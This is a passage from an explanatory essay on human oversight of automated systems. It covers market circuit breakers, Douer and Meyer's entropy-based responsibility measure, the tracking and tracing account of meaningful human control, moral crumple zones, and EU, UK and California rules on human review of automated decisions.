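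The US government's investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* gives the current rules. If the S&P 500 falls 7% before 3:25 p.m., trading in all US shares stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops trading again, and a 20% fall ends it for the day. A fall as large as the Dow's in 2010 would now reach the first threshold. Trading in a single share pauses for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of its price band for 15 seconds.

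Demetis and Lee see automatic pauses as further evidence for their view, because people need more technology to control the technology they have. People do depend on it, but they can depend on a safeguard without losing control to it. A fuse also limits other technology, and people still choose the current at which it blows.

This argument is more convincing when applied to one firm or exchange acting alone. When prices moved sharply, the New York Stock Exchange switched those shares from automatic trading to a slower auction run by a person. Some critics said this made the crash worse because orders went to other exchanges still trading automatically. Others thought the delay attracted buyers. If the critics were right, human judgement on one exchange was of little use while its rivals traded without it. A pause across all exchanges avoids this problem, but someone needs the authority to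 impose it.

The word "uses" also goes too far, because the software had no aims of its own. The fund company wanted protection against losses, and the high-frequency traders wanted profits. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. His share in the crash is disputed, but his case shows that a court could still hold a person responsible for how he used trading software.

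Control after the event is easier in markets, because an exchange can cancel a trade. A missile strike or a collision cannot be undone, so people have to exercise control earlier, through the system's design and limits or through someone with enough time to step in.

### A measure of human responsibility

When a person and a machine decide together, it can be difficult to tell how much the person contributed. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a number for it. They ask how much uncertainty about the outcome remains once the machine's output is known:

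human responsibility = H(outcome, given the machine's output) ÷ H(outcome)

H stands for entropy, which is uncertainty measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has 0. The measure therefore runs from 0, when the machine's output fully determines the outcome, to 1, when the output gives no information about it.

Suppose a bank's software recommends approving half of all loans and refusing the other half. A loan officer who always follows it scores 0, because anyone who sees the recommendation knows what she will do. If she instead departs from it at random in 10% of cases, approvals and refusals remain equally common, so the entropy of the outcome is 1 bit. The entropy that remains after the recommendation is:

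−(0.1 × log₂ 0.1) − (0.9 × log₂ 0.9) = 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 bits

Her score is about 0.47 (0.47 ÷ 1). Entropy rises steeply at first, so even a few departures produce a fairly high score, and 0.47 does not mean that she is responsible for 47% of the loans.

| Share of recommendations she departs from | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 3.2% | 0.20 |
| **10%** | **0.47** |
| 50% | 1 |
| 100% | 0 |

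The 3.2% row is based on how often Catalan officials changed the RisCanvi program's assessments of prisoners. The officials' real score would differ because RisCanvi's outcomes are not equally common.

The last two rows show that the measure captures independence, not quality. An officer who ignores the software and tosses a coin gets the highest possible score. One who always does the opposite of what the software decides scores 0, because her decisions are perfectly predictable from the software's. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time and makes both kinds of error equally often. An officer who corrects every mistake and changes nothing else scores 0.47, and all her decisions are right. An officer who departs from the software at random in 10% of cases gets the same score, but only 82% of her decisions are right. To tell these two officers apart, a bank would need the joint-accuracy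 formula for approvals.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a simulated weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets while an operator makes the final choice. The operator and the machine each have their own information, and Douer and Meyer rate how well each can tell targets from similar objects. The operator's score on the measure drops below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good at this as the operator, and is close to 0 when the machine is more than three times as good. The operator's authority stays the same, but a sensible operator has less reason to use it as the machine's advantage grows.

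The score can rise again when the operator and the designers have different priorities. An operator may think that attacking a civilian is far worse than the designers assumed, and so demand much stronger evidence. When the machine was three times as good but the two evidence thresholds differed more than tenfold, the score rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

The model gives the same score to a person in the loop and a person on the loop. Douer and Meyer conclude that the two arrangements may differ less than people think. But their model leaves out time, which is often why a veto fails. They also assume that the operator is perfectly rational and knows how good the machine is. Someone affected by automation bias would follow the machine more often and contribute less than the model predicts.

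Experiments give the measure some support. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), people contributed more and felt more responsible in the conditions where the model predicted a higher score. Their actual contribution accounted for about half of the effect on how responsible they felt. People apparently notice when their decisions make little difference, although their employer or a court may still hold them fully responsible.

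### Meaningful human control

Douer and Meyer assume that meaningful human control requires a person to have some causal effect on the outcome. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven instead set two conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system does what the relevant people have good reason to want. The second, tracing, is that someone can properly answer for it.

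Tracking requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted the idea from theories of free will in which people control their actions if they would act differently given a good enough reason. A car that brakes for a pedestrian tracks its designers' reason not to hit people. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco failed this condition when it pulled over with a woman trapped underneath. Its designers had good reason to want it to stay still, but the software did not recognise that she was there.

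Tracing requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The officer who ordered Patriot launchers to ready status in 2003 was apparently unaware that the software was in automatic mode and so lacked that understanding, which means that giving the order was not enough to satisfy the condition.

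These conditions don't require anyone to be in the loop. The F-16's ground-collision system pulls the aircraft up without asking the pilot. The pilot would score close to 0 on Douer and Meyer's measure for that decision. But the system does what the pilot would want, and engineers and commanders understand when it acts, so on the philosophers' account it can be under meaningful human control. A loan officer who approves every recommendation without reading it is in the loop, but may satisfy neither condition.

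The philosophers' account seems closer to what most people want from control, at least for a narrow task everyone agrees on. It is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. The selling algorithm in the Flash Crash followed its user's instruction to match trading volume but did not account for other investors' interest in an orderly market. Someone has to decide whose reasons the system should track, and the account leaves open who that should be.

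Tracing also becomes difficult when many people each understand a small part of a system. Nobody could answer for the whole crash, only the fund company for its own selling rule. An organisation could reduce this problem by naming one person to answer for a system before it goes into use and making sure that person understands how the parts fit together, since without that understanding they would only take the blame.

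### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, protecting the system and the company behind it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, a serious mistake that the designers of the control room had made much more likely.

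As that case shows, a person in a moral crumple zone can still be at fault. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the test car's supervisor but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault for being distracted, but Uber had chosen to put one person in the car and rely on her in an emergency. Courts can also divide responsibility, as the Miami jury did when it assigned a third to Tesla.

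Companies and lawmakers may create more of these positions when they add a person to a system that worries them. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price warn against treating this as a cure-all. Pairing a person with a machine can combine the weaknesses of both, or add new ones that come from handing work back and forth. The scholars think lawmakers often assume it will combine the strengths of both.

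They recommend first deciding what role the person should have, and list nine possibilities. A person may be there to correct errors, keep things going in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, treat the people affected with dignity, or be accountable. A person may also be there to slow the process down, help people use the system, preserve a job, or show that someone is paying attention.

Each role needs different conditions. A benefits officer who corrects errors needs time, training and information that the software did not use. One who explains refusals needs to know the reasons for them, but may not need the power to change them. Some roles conflict. For example, an officer meant to slow the process down can't also meet a target of 60 cases an hour. If nobody specifies an officer's role, the officer may have no function except to be held accountable for the decisions.

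A good test of any law that requires human involvement is whether it specifies the person's role and supports them in it. A law that does so may protect people, but one that requires only a person's presence may create a moral crumple zone, where that person is blamed for failures they had little control over.

### Automated decisions under European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan or a job would usually qualify, but recommending a film would not.

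An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include suitable safeguards.

Article 22 therefore provides for two kinds of reviewer. One takes part beforehand, so that the decision is not solely automated, and the other reviews an automated decision afterwards if the person affected asks. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

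The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. If a clerk's approval counted as human involvement, a company could avoid the restrictions by having a clerk approve everything.

The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It gave her the score and a general description of the method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision.

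The court ruled that the score itself was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the lender's decision counted, the woman could have been left with no one to explain the score, since SCHUFA could deny making a decision and the lender did not know how the score was produced.

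A reviewer at a lender must therefore do more than pass on the result of a score, though the court did not specify how much more. Douer and Meyer's measure offers one way to think about this. If lenders approved and refused equally often and departed from the score in 1% of cases, the measure would give a value of 0.08, which looks like drawing strongly on the score. But the measure could not show whether a lender that departed more often had good reasons, so it would be a poor legal test by itself.

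Courts have applied similar reasoning to dismissals. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on those who make and use high-risk AI systems, including ones for hiring, firing and credit scoring. Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

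- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The organisation that uses the system must in turn choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. These requirements are much more detailed than the GDPR's, but they do not require a person to approve every decision. For many systems, a person on the loop could be enough.

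Article 14 is stricter about software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities. If each reviewer catches 40% of false matches and they judge independently, together they will catch 64%. If the second reviewer sees that the first has already agreed, the gain will probably be smaller.

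The duty to stay aware of automation bias is the weakest item on the list. Clinicians have followed bad advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable. Being able to interpret and reverse an output is also of little use to someone who has 20 seconds per case, and Article 14 sets no minimum review time.

None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2027. An amending law moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, people in the EU depend mainly on the GDPR.

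### Looser rules in the United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and loosened the rules on automated decisions with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Significant automated decisions used to be banned unless an exception applied. Organisations can now make most of them, provided they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for human intervention and contest it.

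The old restriction largely remains for health data and other sensitive information, so the change gives hospitals little new freedom. The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", which puts into law roughly what European regulators had said in guidance. To judge whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

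For ordinary data, the main effect is that a person reviews the decision after it is made, and only if someone asks, instead of beforehand. This reviewer needs enough information and authority to reach a different decision, but sees few of the mistakes. As an invented example, suppose software wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 10% of them appeal and the reviewer reverses 60% of those refusals, 60 people get the right decision and 940 do not. People whom the software wrongly accepted have no reason to appeal.

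Review on request still has an advantage over routine approval. The reviewer has a specific complaint to consider, often with facts the software lacked, such as a repaid debt. The reviewer also has fewer cases and can spend longer on each. Review on request works best when people learn of the decision promptly, understand the reason for it and can wait for a correction.

### Dismissals in California

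In 2026 California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone, so a person has to take part before the worker loses the job. Under the British approach, the worker can appeal after being fired, but may have gone weeks without pay by the time they win.

The protection depends on how a person has to take part, since a manager could approve every dismissal without reading it. A broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025 was more specific. It would have required employers that relied mainly on software to have a reviewer gather other relevant information, such as personnel files, managers' evaluations and the employee's work.

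From January 2027, businesses covered by California's privacy regulations must apply a similar test to significant decisions. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An employer could show that its managers meet this test by recording what they read and why they agreed or disagreed with the output.
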